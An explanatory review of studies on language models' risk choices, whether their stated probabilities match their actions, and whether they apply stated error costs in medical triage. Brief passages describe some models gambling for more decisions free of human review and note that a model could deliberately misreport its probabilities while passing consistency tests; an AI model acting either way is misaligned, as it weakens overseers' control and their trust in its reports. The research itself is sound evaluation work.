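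An instruction to maximize also has more influence in some situations than in others. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the wording of realistic scenarios, including by adding a sentence that told the model its goal was to maximize the quantity at stake. That sentence caused most of the variation in the model's choices in scenarios that left open whether more of the quantity was all that mattered, such as a decision about agricultural policy. In these scenarios, the full set of rewordings moved the value the model placed on the gamble by 15% to 24% of the distance between the gamble's worst and best outcomes. The shift was at most 6% in scenarios where a poor outcome had a drastic stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. In those cases, the model apparently treated avoiding the disaster as a fixed rule.

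Some researchers describe a person and leave the model to infer the risk attitude. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of people who had answered lottery surveys in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and told the models to answer as those people. Both models chose more cautiously than the real respondents, and GPT-4o was further off than o1-mini. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, prompts in Chinese produced a worse match than prompts in English. People of the same age and income can differ widely in how they feel about risk, so a demographic profile gives the model little information about which risk attitude to adopt.

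People can instead describe their attitude in their own words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Each person later made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 71% of these from the written instructions alone and 74% from the person's 13 earlier choices alone. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy it achieved with the written instructions.

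Failure to follow instructions explains at most part of the missing 29%. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, the agent predicted about as well as it did from the earlier choices, so much of the difficulty lay in what people had written. People are also sometimes inconsistent. Someone may prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, yet prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. Ellis and Huang found that people who often showed such patterns were harder to predict, especially from their written instructions. Most people probably wouldn't think to mention such a pattern. Participants also couldn't tell which method served them better, and picked the more accurate agent about as often as they would have by chance.

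A number such as β describes a client's attitude to risk more precisely than words do. Buchanan and Foster set β by training two versions of Llama 3.1 8B instead of through the prompt. They trained one towards 0.0001, which is close to ignoring risk, and the other towards 0.0045. On portfolios that the models hadn't seen in training, the estimated values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both miss their targets by slightly more than the margin of error, but the differences would rarely change a choice. The trained models also split their choices almost evenly between identical portfolios. However, a client with a different attitude to risk needs a differently trained model.

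Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, changed how much risk Gemma 2 9B took by altering its internal activations while it was choosing. They derived the adjustment from the model's earlier choices between gambles. The model made riskier choices when they added the adjustment and safer ones when they subtracted it. An adjustment based on words associated with risk and safety had little effect.

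### Correct arithmetic followed by a different choice

A model can calculate the average payoffs correctly and then choose the option with the lower average. The St. Petersburg game is an extreme case. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss, so the average prize is infinite. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) had models work out this average before naming the most they would pay to play. Still, 23 of the 28 responses gave a finite amount, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the replies. These low bids broke no instruction, since the prompt asked what the models would pay, and they are sensible because nobody could pay out an infinite prize.

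Mikaelson and colleagues looked for the same gap on a larger scale. They collected 13,538 replies in which older and newer models turned down the option with the higher expected value, and had two other AI models classify the explanations. Most models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies; the exceptions were GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). The stated values were rarely wrong, so poor arithmetic explains few of these choices. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to the scenario, although a written explanation may not reflect what produced the choice.

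In one scenario, the model manages a pension fund for teachers and can take a certain 6% a year or an even chance of 12% or 2%. Claude Opus 5 correctly calculated that the gamble averaged 7%, but chose the certain 6%. It argued that a pension fund must pay fixed benefits and that a decade at 2% could lead to cuts. The prompt didn't tell it to maximize the average return, so this was a judgment about what the teachers needed. If the prompt had set that goal, the same choice would have violated the instructions.

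The number in a prompt may also measure something the model doesn't treat as a benefit. Another scenario offered an AI system a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or a gamble that averaged 45. Opus 5 chose the 14, on the grounds that more independence was not a goal in itself. When the guaranteed number was 34, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compared it with 45 and took the gamble.

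A safety filter often blocked requests to Claude Opus 5.5, leaving no choice to score. It blocked every request in which the model gambled for itself and 69% of those in which the model gambled for a person. In the scenario about independent decisions, it blocked 89% of requests that described the gamble first and 1% of those that described the sure option first. Mikaelson and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis because of this blocking.

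Other model families have moved towards treating every scenario as an arithmetic problem. Among choices of the option with the higher average payoff, the share of explanations that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. A model that does this will usually do well when the user wants the highest average payoff. It is more likely to choose badly when the user cares about something the stated numbers leave out, such as whether a pension fund can still pay its members after a bad decade.

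## Which probability should a model's choice be judged against?

The gambles came with stated odds, but a clinic's prompt contains only a patient's record, so the model must estimate the odds itself. A researcher can then judge its choice only against the odds the model believes, and must decide which number to count as that belief.

Suppose a model is instructed to screen any patient whose chance of kidney disease is above 10%. It reports a 15% chance for one patient but declines to screen. The model may have ignored the threshold, or it may have applied the threshold correctly to an unreported estimate, such as 8%. In the second case, the fault is that the model reported a different probability from the one it used.

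### Two tests of a reported belief

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests of whether a reported probability could be the belief behind a model's choices. Neither test requires a stated payoff or an assumption about how bad the model considers each error.

The first test checks whether the model's action gives information about the outcome that its reported probability leaves out. Suppose a model reports a 15% chance of disease for each of 100 patients and screens 40 of them. If the 15% reflects all the information the model used, the disease should be about equally common among screened and unscreened patients. If instead 12 of the 40 screened patients have the disease (30%) and only 3 of the other 60 do (5%), the model's choices reflected differences in risk that its reported probabilities did not.

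A reported probability can pass this test without being accurate. If 40% of the patients in both groups had the disease, the reported 15% would be far too low, but the model's choice would still add no information about which patients had it.

A model that reported random numbers and chose at random would also pass the first test, because neither answer would depend on the patient. The second test therefore requires choices to shift steadily as the reported probability rises. With two actions, the model should never become less likely to screen as that probability rises. If the model can also defer, deferrals can become more common and then less common as it moves from ruling a disease out to diagnosing it.

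To handle this, Yamin and colleagues give each action a score for how much more valuable it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Suppose ruling out scores 0, deferring 0.5 and diagnosing 1:

| Reported belief | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Middle | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.40 |
| High | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.95 |

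The average score rises at every step, so these choices pass. Since nobody knows the model's real scores, the researchers search for scores that make the smallest increase as large as possible. If that increase is still negative, no set of scores can make the choices pass.

Both requirements follow from a loose definition of rational choice. Yamin and colleagues imagine a chooser who sets the chance of taking each action so as to maximize

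average expected utility − a penalty that depends only on the chances

The penalty allows for imperfect choosers, such as one who usually takes the best action but sometimes slips, or one who is reluctant to depart from a default policy. If such a chooser believes two patients are equally likely to be ill, it has the same probability of taking each action for both. Any difference in the actions it takes is due to chance, so it can't reveal which patient is ill. The first test follows from this, and also holds for choosers who dislike risk or losses. The second test follows because actions that suit ill patients gain value relative to the others as the believed probability of illness rises, so the chooser shifts towards them.

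If a model passes both tests, a chooser who believed the reported probabilities and copied the model's chance of each action at each belief would produce the same data. Passing the first test means that the chooser's actions would be related to the true outcomes exactly as the model's are, and passing the second means that some set of utilities makes this behaviour near-rational. No further analysis of the data could therefore distinguish the model from this chooser without an extra assumption about what the model values.

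Yamin and colleagues say that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting, so passing doesn't prove that the reports are honest. For example, suppose a model always reported half the probability it acted on. It would still have the same underlying belief about patients with the same reported probability, and its choices would still shift steadily, so it would pass. But if it screened patients when the probability it acted on was above 10%, it would appear to screen them above 5%. A researcher who had told it to use a 5% threshold would wrongly conclude that it complied.

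A model can also fail the tests even if it reports its probabilities honestly. The tests assume that the value of an action depends only on whether the patient is ill. Without this assumption, a researcher could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model favours screening certain kinds of patient. A model that screens everyone with high blood pressure because a guideline recommends it would break the assumption, and its choices would carry extra information about the disease.

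### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to diagnoses of structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They used 200 cases for each task and repeated every question five times. The models gave a probability in one context, and in another they chose whether to diagnose, rule out or defer. The prompts did not specify any penalties.

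All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. The researchers also measured how much information was missing from the reported probabilities. They trained a statistical model to predict the true diagnosis from the reported probability, then added the language model's action as an input and measured how much the squared error fell.

| Model | Average fall in error after adding the action | Tasks with clearly steady choices |
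|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The gaps are small for the stronger models, and in half of the 16 combinations the fall in error wasn't clearly above zero. The gaps also depend on the task. Adding the action reduced the error by an average of 16% for heart disease but only 2% for fever. Even for GPT-5 with high reasoning, adding the action reduced the heart disease error by 10%.

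Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed the second test. Six more, including all four for diabetes, were consistent with steady choices but inconclusive, and only Llama on fever clearly failed. The two tests can give very different results for the same combination. Llama's choices about crying infants shifted more steadily with its reported probability than those of any other combination, but they also revealed the most extra information.

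Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. When the researchers adjusted the reported probabilities to match how often each condition really occurred, all 16 combinations still failed, and the estimated gap grew in 15 of them. This adjustment can't recover a difference between two patients if the model gave both the same probability.

Random variation may explain part of the gap. When the researchers repeated the same question, the reported probabilities had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on average. If each report is a noisy measure of a steadier belief, and the model acts on that belief, its choice will contain information that the report lacks. Suppose the model's underlying probabilities for two patients are 10% and 20%, but it reports 15% for both. Screening only the second patient would be sensible, but the choice would appear to draw on something the model didn't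 report.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the reported probabilities were consistent with one another. When a detail about a patient is unknown, the model's probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities it would give for each possible value of that detail, weighted by the probability it assigns to each value. The models broke this rule by much more than a conventional statistical predictor did, and those that did well on the tests of choices didn't necessarily follow it more closely. A model's probabilities can therefore guide its choices reasonably well even when they are inconsistent.

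### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

Since a single report is noisy, Smolin and Wilder infer the model's belief from many answers. They assume that the belief in each case is one hidden number between 0 and 1, and that all 16 answers they collected for the case depend on it, with some randomness. They expect reported probabilities to scatter around this number and decisions to follow the S-shaped curve described earlier, with the hidden number in place of the reported one, so a higher belief can only make the model more likely to act.

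Suppose a model reports a probability of 15% for a patient but screens that patient only when the stated threshold is 5%, not when it is 10% or higher. Its choices suggest a belief between 5% and 10%, which is lower than the one it reported. The method estimates a compromise between the two, giving more weight to the kinds of answer that were more reliable in other cases.

If a model's answers had nothing in common, no such number would predict them. Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on part of the 500 cases in each of their three fields (kidney screening, Werewolf and social science experiments). On the held-back cases, they predicted the 13 decisions from the three answers about likelihood, then the three answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than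 chance.

The more capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and accuracy broadly rose with general capability. The researchers also fitted the curves on two of the three payoff wordings and two of the three fields, then tested them on the remaining wording in the remaining field. The predictions for the strongest models were still highly accurate.

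A flexible enough formula could reduce almost any behaviour to one number, so it matters that the curves are simple. Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second hidden number and, separately, letting the curves bend more freely. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single reported probability recovered over 90% of the improvement over chance achieved by all the other answers together. Chance is a concordance of 0.50, so if the other answers together reached 0.90, the single report would need to reach at least 0.86. Asking for a number is therefore a good way to measure these models' beliefs. It works less well for weak models, whose inferred beliefs are also less closely related to their actions.

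Smolin and Wilder ran a version of the first test from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using the inferred belief instead of a single report. For capable models, the leftover information in a decision averaged less than 5% of the outcome's overall frequency. This version is easier to pass because the decisions helped determine the inferred belief. Still, the result fits the idea that noise in single reports causes some of the failures in the medical tasks.

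A model can be predictable without following the instructed rule. For example, if the prompt said to screen when the probability was above 10% and the model always used 25% as its threshold instead, its choices would be easy to predict.

### Beliefs that change during reasoning

The reasoning that models write before they answer differs from run to run. To measure how much this affects their beliefs, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each field without asking for a number. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case, then sampled five answers to a request for a probability after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities reported for the same case came from differences in the reasoning.

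The usual practice of asking for a belief and a choice in separate contexts can make a model seem to contradict itself even when each run is consistent, because its reasoning may lead to a different probability each time. Suppose the threshold for screening a patient is a 10% risk. In one run, the model may arrive at 12% and choose to screen. In another, it may arrive at 8% and report that as its belief.

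If a researcher asks for both answers in one conversation, the stated probability can change the decision, as noted earlier. The researcher can avoid both problems with the branching method, which copies the same reasoning into two contexts so that the probability can be requested in one and the decision in the other. When Smolin and Wilder did this, answers from the same piece of reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers from different pieces did. Answers from different pieces were usually still informative about one another, so the runs shared much of their belief.

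Reasoning can also change a model's choice without changing its beliefs about the facts. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small maze. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. The preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, after an average of six changes.

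Over the same period, the model's accuracy on questions about the maze rose only from 82.8% to 83.0%. Okcu and colleagues observed 682 changes in the preferred direction, and only 14 coincided with a change in whether the model's description of its situation was correct. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. The model could see the whole maze, so it faced less uncertainty than a model judging a patient's risk, and a medical choice may depend more on changes in belief.

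The written reasoning strongly affected the choice. When the researchers paired one position in the maze with reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of about 60% to 67% to the direction that matched that reasoning and 13% to 17% to the direction it had originally chosen.

Researchers can try to read a model's belief from its internal activations instead of relying on its reports, but only an intervention can show whether the number they read drives the model's choice. In the same maze, Okcu and colleagues could read from the activations how decided the model was, but adding an adjustment associated with a particular direction made the model choose that direction only 3.6% of the time, as often as a random adjustment of the same size did. Other internal signals do affect choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers altered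 activations and changed how often models abstained, with 67% of the effect coming through changes in the models' confidence.

### Bets that contradict stated confidence

The evidence so far suggests that reported probabilities are a reasonable guide to the choices of strong models, but *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found much larger contradictions. The researchers measured the beliefs of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They either asked the model to state a probability or asked for a true-or-false answer and measured the probability the model gave to each option.

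In a separate prompt, they gave the models a market probability for the event and told them to make their own estimate and bet up to $100 based on it. A model that estimates a 60% chance should bet on the event when the market probability is 45.4%. It should stake the full $100 if told to maximize its average winnings, but about $27 if told to maximize the average logarithm of its money, which penalizes large losses more heavily.

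The share of bets that matched a model's reported belief was at most 79%, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. Most of the models could do the task in principle, since all except Gemma 2 9B bet on the correct side at both market prices when the event was a fair coin landing heads. Each model's bets on real events were consistent with each other, though not with its reported beliefs. The sides it chose under the two objectives had a correlation of around 90%.

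The betting prompt included the market's probability, which the request for a belief did not. A sensible forecaster might treat that probability as evidence about the event. But a forecaster who starts at 60% and moves part of the way towards 45.4% should still bet on the event, only with less conviction. The market's probability can explain a change of side only if the model forms a new estimate around it instead of adjusting the old one. The stable bets are compatible with that explanation, and also with a habit such as favouring the less likely outcome.

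Pal and colleagues found weaker contradictions in two other experiments. In the first, models answering trivia questions could call a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence and searching were almost unrelated. In the second, a user told the model its answer was wrong. On a scale where 1 means the model always defended its more confident answers more often, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 and GPT-4o 0.84, compared with 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither experiment set an exact threshold, so they could test only whether choices moved in the right direction.

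Better-calibrated models weren't reliably more consistent. Across the experiments, consistency had an average correlation of only 0.17 with calibration, compared with 0.51 with task performance. Both figures are rough because they come from only seven models, but they support the view that the most accurate probability isn't necessarily the one that best matches a model's choices.

Pal and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. Their methods of obtaining beliefs may have missed the belief the models acted on, or the models may have had no fixed belief.

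### Why the findings differ

Part of the difference comes from the models tested. Smolin and Wilder's strongest results come from newer systems such as GPT-5.6 Terra, and the beliefs of their weaker models also predicted choices poorly. Capability can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller open models in Pal and colleagues' experiments.

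The scoring also differs. Smolin and Wilder fit a separate curve to each kind of decision in their main analysis, so a model that applies the wrong threshold can still score well if it acts more readily on cases it considers more likely. Pal and colleagues count every bet on the wrong side of the market price as a contradiction. A model that tends to avoid bets on unlikely events would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Smolin and Wilder also gave the same evidence in all their prompts, whereas Pal and colleagues showed the market price only when they asked for a bet.

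Giving a model the probability is a direct way to find out whether its belief or its decision is at fault. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.5 the probability and the penalty for each error and asked only for the action. With medium reasoning, the model reliably chose the action that the probability implied. When its action in one context contradicts the belief it reported in another, it therefore probably acted on a different belief, since it can apply the penalties correctly. Without reasoning, it chose the implied action only 87% to 90% of the time, so some of its errors are failures to apply the penalties.

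Sun and colleagues also point out that a choice can be better than the reported belief implies. Suppose a patient's true risk is 30%, the threshold for ordering a test is 20%, and a model reports a risk of 8% but orders the test. The model has broken the rule if judged against its reported 8%, but it made the right choice given the true risk, perhaps because it used evidence that its reported risk didn't reflect.

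A single choice that contradicts the model's reported probability is therefore weak evidence of non-compliance when that probability is close to the threshold. Given the run-to-run variation in the medical tasks, a model that reports 15% and declines to screen at a 10% threshold could easily have been acting on an estimate of 8%. If it reports 60% and still declines, that variation probably doesn't explain the choice. Averaging several reports reduces the uncertainty due to variation, but it can't correct for a consistent difference between the probability a model reports and the one it acts on.

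## Do models act on the stated costs of false alarms and misses?

When a hospital tells a model how bad each kind of error is, the model needs to combine that information with its own estimate of a patient's risk. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues tested this in emergency triage, running six models at three reasoning settings each. The more capable models generally changed their recommendations as the stated costs required, but some models changed theirs too little, and a few hardly changed them at all.

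### The failure behind the triage study

The study began with the poor results of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex or added a friend's mistaken opinion about the symptoms. The service had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department at once. It chose the emergency department for only 31 of the 64 clear emergencies (48%) and told the other 33 patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also sent about 10% of the patients who didn't need emergency care to the emergency department.

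Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that very urgent and very mild cases may be rare in the training data, which would bias the model towards intermediate answers. One of the journal's reviewers gave a similar explanation in the published *Peer Review File*. Yamin and colleagues instead suspected that the underlying model could recognize emergencies but required too high a probability of an emergency before referring anyone.

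To separate the two explanations, the researchers asked models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care, then calculated how often a randomly chosen emergency received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The models scored between 0.95 and 0.99, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health. A model can rank patients well and still miss many emergencies. If it gave every emergency a 30% probability and everyone else 10%, it would rank patients perfectly, but a threshold of 50% would miss every emergency.

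When the prompt stated no costs, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. They therefore ranked patients about as well as GPT-5-mini did but referred them much more readily than ChatGPT Health did.

The ranking scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the 64 emergencies are variants of only four descriptions. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed. Yamin and colleagues also used an expanded set of 1,248 cases. It counts 640 as emergencies, including those where physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. With high reasoning, the models scored 0.88 to 0.94 on this set. These scores are better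 evidence of how well the models rank patients, because the emergencies come from 40 descriptions.

### What a stated ratio changed

In the triage prompts, a patient describes their symptoms and asks whether they should be admitted to the emergency room now. One patient is a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once that morning and now feels fine. The model can reply only yes or no.

Yamin and colleagues describe the stated priorities as the kind of plain guidance a clinical service might give, but the prompt they print is more explicit. It lists a cost of 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and instructs the model to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. A model's failure to comply therefore can't be blamed on a vague objective.

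The seven ratios required very different policies:

| Cost of a miss : cost of an unnecessary referral | Refer above | Patient with a 15% chance of an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1:100 | 99.0% | Don't refer |
| 1:10 | 90.9% | Don't refer |
| 1:5 | 83.3% | Don't refer |
| 1:1 | 50.0% | Don't refer |
| 5:1 | 16.7% | Don't refer |
| 10:1 | 9.1% | Refer |
| 100:1 | 1.0% | Refer |

When GPT-5-mini with reasoning was given a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. On the expanded set, the share rose by roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against over-referral explains much of ChatGPT Health's poor record.

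A cost ratio can't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. It only moves the threshold, which selects among the trade-offs that the model's ranking of patients allows. Suppose a model's probabilities would let it catch 80% of emergencies while wrongly referring 10% of other patients. A service that also wrongly refers 10% but catches only 48% of emergencies has a further problem that changing the threshold can't fix. ChatGPT Health had a gap of this kind compared with GPT-5-mini's probabilities, although it was much smaller on the expanded set. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the service may not have applied a single consistent policy.

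The service's explanations give that view some support. In the asthma cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the service identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of respiratory failure, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Someone who argues case by case like this may refer one patient but not another at equal risk.

Yamin and colleagues could not test whether a stated ratio would have improved ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI no longer offers the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues used and has not disclosed its full configuration. The improvement therefore applies to GPT-5-mini under Yamin and colleagues' own prompts.

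### Which models followed the costs

Yamin and colleagues measured compliance using cost ratios inferred from the models' decisions, as Yamin, Tang and colleagues had done for diagnoses. When no priorities were stated, all 18 configurations treated missed emergencies as worse than false alarms, with ratios ranging from moderate to strong. A model that is cautious by default on this measure can still miss many emergencies if its probabilities are too low.

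These defaults make ratios below 1 the hardest part of the test, because a model given a ratio of 1:10 has to leave at home many patients it would normally refer.

| Configuration | Response to the stated ratios |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, including with minimal reasoning | Followed them closely |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed them closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models, without reasoning | Stayed within a narrow range of low thresholds |
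| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at all reasoning settings | Moved in the right direction, but too little |

The models without reasoning kept referring patients too readily when told that unnecessary referrals were the worse error. They did the same when the researchers gave them a probability threshold instead of the costs. A model told to refer at a probability of at least 0.91 doesn't have to work out the threshold from the costs, so difficulty with that step can't be the whole explanation. It still has to estimate the patient's risk and compare it with the threshold. Because the reply could contain only a yes or a no, a model without hidden reasoning couldn't write out either step.

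Comparing GPT-5-mini with and without reasoning gives good evidence that reasoning helps, because the model is otherwise the same. GPT-5.4 shows that a more capable model can need very little reasoning. The Claude models already did some reasoning at their lowest setting, and more reasoning didn't remove the problem.

#### What a dampened response means

The paper plots Claude's recovered ratios without listing them, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model behaves as though the ratio were 1:2 when the prompt states 1:10, and 20:1 when the prompt states 100:1. It has moved in the right direction both times, but not far enough. Its threshold is 67% instead of 91% in the first case, and 4.8% instead of 1% in the second.

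Under the 1:10 instruction, this model would refer a patient with an 80% chance of an emergency, although referring has an expected cost of 2 (20% of 10) and not referring has an expected cost of 0.8 (80% of 1). Under the 100:1 instruction, it would not refer a patient with a 3% chance, although not referring has an expected cost of 3 and referring has an expected cost of 0.97. The stated ratio grew by a factor of 1,000 between the two prompts, but the ratio implied by the model's choices grew by a factor of only 40. On a logarithmic scale, the implied ratio changed 53% as much as it should have.

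The same model could look almost perfect at a moderate ratio. If its response were dampened equally across the whole range, it would treat a stated ratio of 5:1 as about 4:1, and its threshold would be 20% instead of 16.7%. Few patients would fall between those thresholds, so testing only at 5:1 would probably not reveal the problem. This is one reason Yamin and colleagues recommend testing models across a range of priorities.

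Claude's dampened response looks more like a pull towards moderate policies than medical caution, because it referred too many patients at 1:10 and too few at 100:1. A model that always leaned towards safety would also refer too many at 1:10, but it would readily refer almost everyone at 100:1. Random choice probably doesn't explain the dampening either. Across the models and ratios, 80% to 100% of decisions generally agreed with a single threshold applied to the model's own probabilities, so a model with a dampened response mostly applies a consistent rule that differs from the one in the prompt.

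The recovered ratios are least certain at the extremes. Thresholds of 1% and 5% lead to different decisions only for patients whose reported probability lies between the two, and a model that reports round numbers may put very few patients there. The reported margins of error are also probably too narrow, because Yamin and colleagues treated all 1,248 cases as separate when they are 78 descriptions in 16 variants each.

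### The same costs in different words

Yamin and colleagues got similar results from costs and from explicit thresholds. Smolin and Wilder included weaker models and found that equivalent wordings could produce different thresholds. They report fitted thresholds for three models of increasing capability: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. They gave each model the matched threshold, cost and bet prompts described earlier, in kidney screening, Werewolf and predicting social science experiments.

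GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were the closest to the instructed ones and were largely the same across wordings. The less capable the model, the further its thresholds were from the instructed ones. The weaker models also applied different thresholds to prompts that called for the same choice, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action. A clinic that rewrote its costs as a bet for such a model could screen fewer patients even though its policy hadn't changed.

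The prompts differ in how much they leave the model to decide. The threshold version states exactly when to screen. The cost version gives the ratio of the two costs but does not tell the model to minimize the expected cost. The bet version drops the screening decision and asks only whether the model would recommend the bet. A dislike of gambling might explain a high threshold for the bet, but it would not explain why the weaker models depart from the explicit threshold.

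Smolin and Wilder's explanation is that weaker models may have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. Such a model could rate one patient as more likely to be ill than another under every wording, yet not consistently identify which patients are above 10%. It would then respond consistently to the evidence but misapply the instructed threshold. This may also be part of the problem for the weaker triage configurations, which reported probabilities within a narrow range. If a model never reports a probability below 20%, thresholds of 9% and 17% both require it to refer every patient.

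All of these prompts asked the model to write out its reasoning before choosing, and Gemma 3 4B still departed from the instructions, so reasoning in writing first is not enough for a weak enough model. The effect of capability is harder to isolate here than the effect of reasoning in the triage study, because the three models come from different developers and differ in much more than capability.

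The results from Werewolf and social science suggest that the pattern isn't limited to medicine, but those domains test low thresholds less well. In the test cases, 48% of the Werewolf targets were werewolves and 40% of the experiments had the effect in question, while only 18% of the patients had kidney disease. A well-informed model would seldom put a target's chance of being a werewolf near 5%, so the fitted threshold for Werewolf depends on few cases near that level. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues state costs for both errors in a wider set of domains, as part of their work on training models to apply stated costs.

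### Choosing the threshold outside the model

A hospital can ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary code apply the costs and make the decision. However, taking the threshold straight from the formula assumes that the probability is accurate.

Most of the triage models were poorly calibrated, so Yamin and colleagues searched for the threshold on each model's reported probabilities that would have minimised total cost against the physicians' labels at ratios of 1:5, 1:1 and 5:1. If a model underestimated risk, its best threshold for a 5:1 policy might be 7% instead of 16.7%, which is equivalent to a ratio of 0.93/0.07, or about 13:1. The hospital could apply the 7% threshold in code or state a ratio of 13:1 in the prompt. The second option works only if the model follows stated ratios accurately.

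To find this threshold, a hospital would need a modest sample of its own cases that clinicians had reviewed. The correction would keep working only while the model ranked patients well and its errors stayed similar. If the model or the kind of patients changed, the hospital would have to estimate the threshold again.

Yamin and colleagues chose the thresholds in the triage study on the same cases they used to show the results, so those thresholds are the best possible in hindsight. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares fitted and formula thresholds on new data, for models that either act automatically or pass an item to a human reviewer. When a wrong action cost as much as ten reviews, the formula required at least 90% confidence before acting. For Jev, a well-calibrated model, the formula's cost was 0.248 reviews per item, close to the 0.234 for a threshold fitted to earlier data.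 For a poorly calibrated version of another model, Laya, the formula's cost was 0.99. Adjusting that model's confidence with a single correction factor reduced the cost to 0.79.

Fitting the threshold became risky when the costs were extreme. When a wrong action cost as much as 100 reviews, the fitted threshold for a different version of Laya depended on a handful of errors, and its average cost on new data was 0.90 reviews per item, compared with 0.59 for the formula. A hospital that wanted a 100:1 policy would face the same difficulty, since its threshold would depend on the few emergencies to which the model had given very low probabilities. The main triage set has four emergency descriptions, far too few to fit such a threshold.

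### What written cases leave out

The replies to the triage research mostly concern the test that Ramaswamy and colleagues ran. In Pulse Today, a publication for British doctors, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and added that the company continuously updates the model.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the first objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave six frontier models the same 60 descriptions, both in the original wording and rewritten as a patient might put them. The models answered either with one of the four triage letters or in free text. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted the free-text answers into letters. For the four emergency descriptions, the table gives the share of responses that recommended something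 less urgent than the emergency department.

| Description | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's wording | Letter | 21% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 50% |

Every free-text answer that counted as a miss was scored as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", but many were more cautious than that. For suspected ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Across all 60 descriptions, 60% of free-text answers gave advice that depended on information missing from the description, and the scoring had to reduce each of these answers to one letter.

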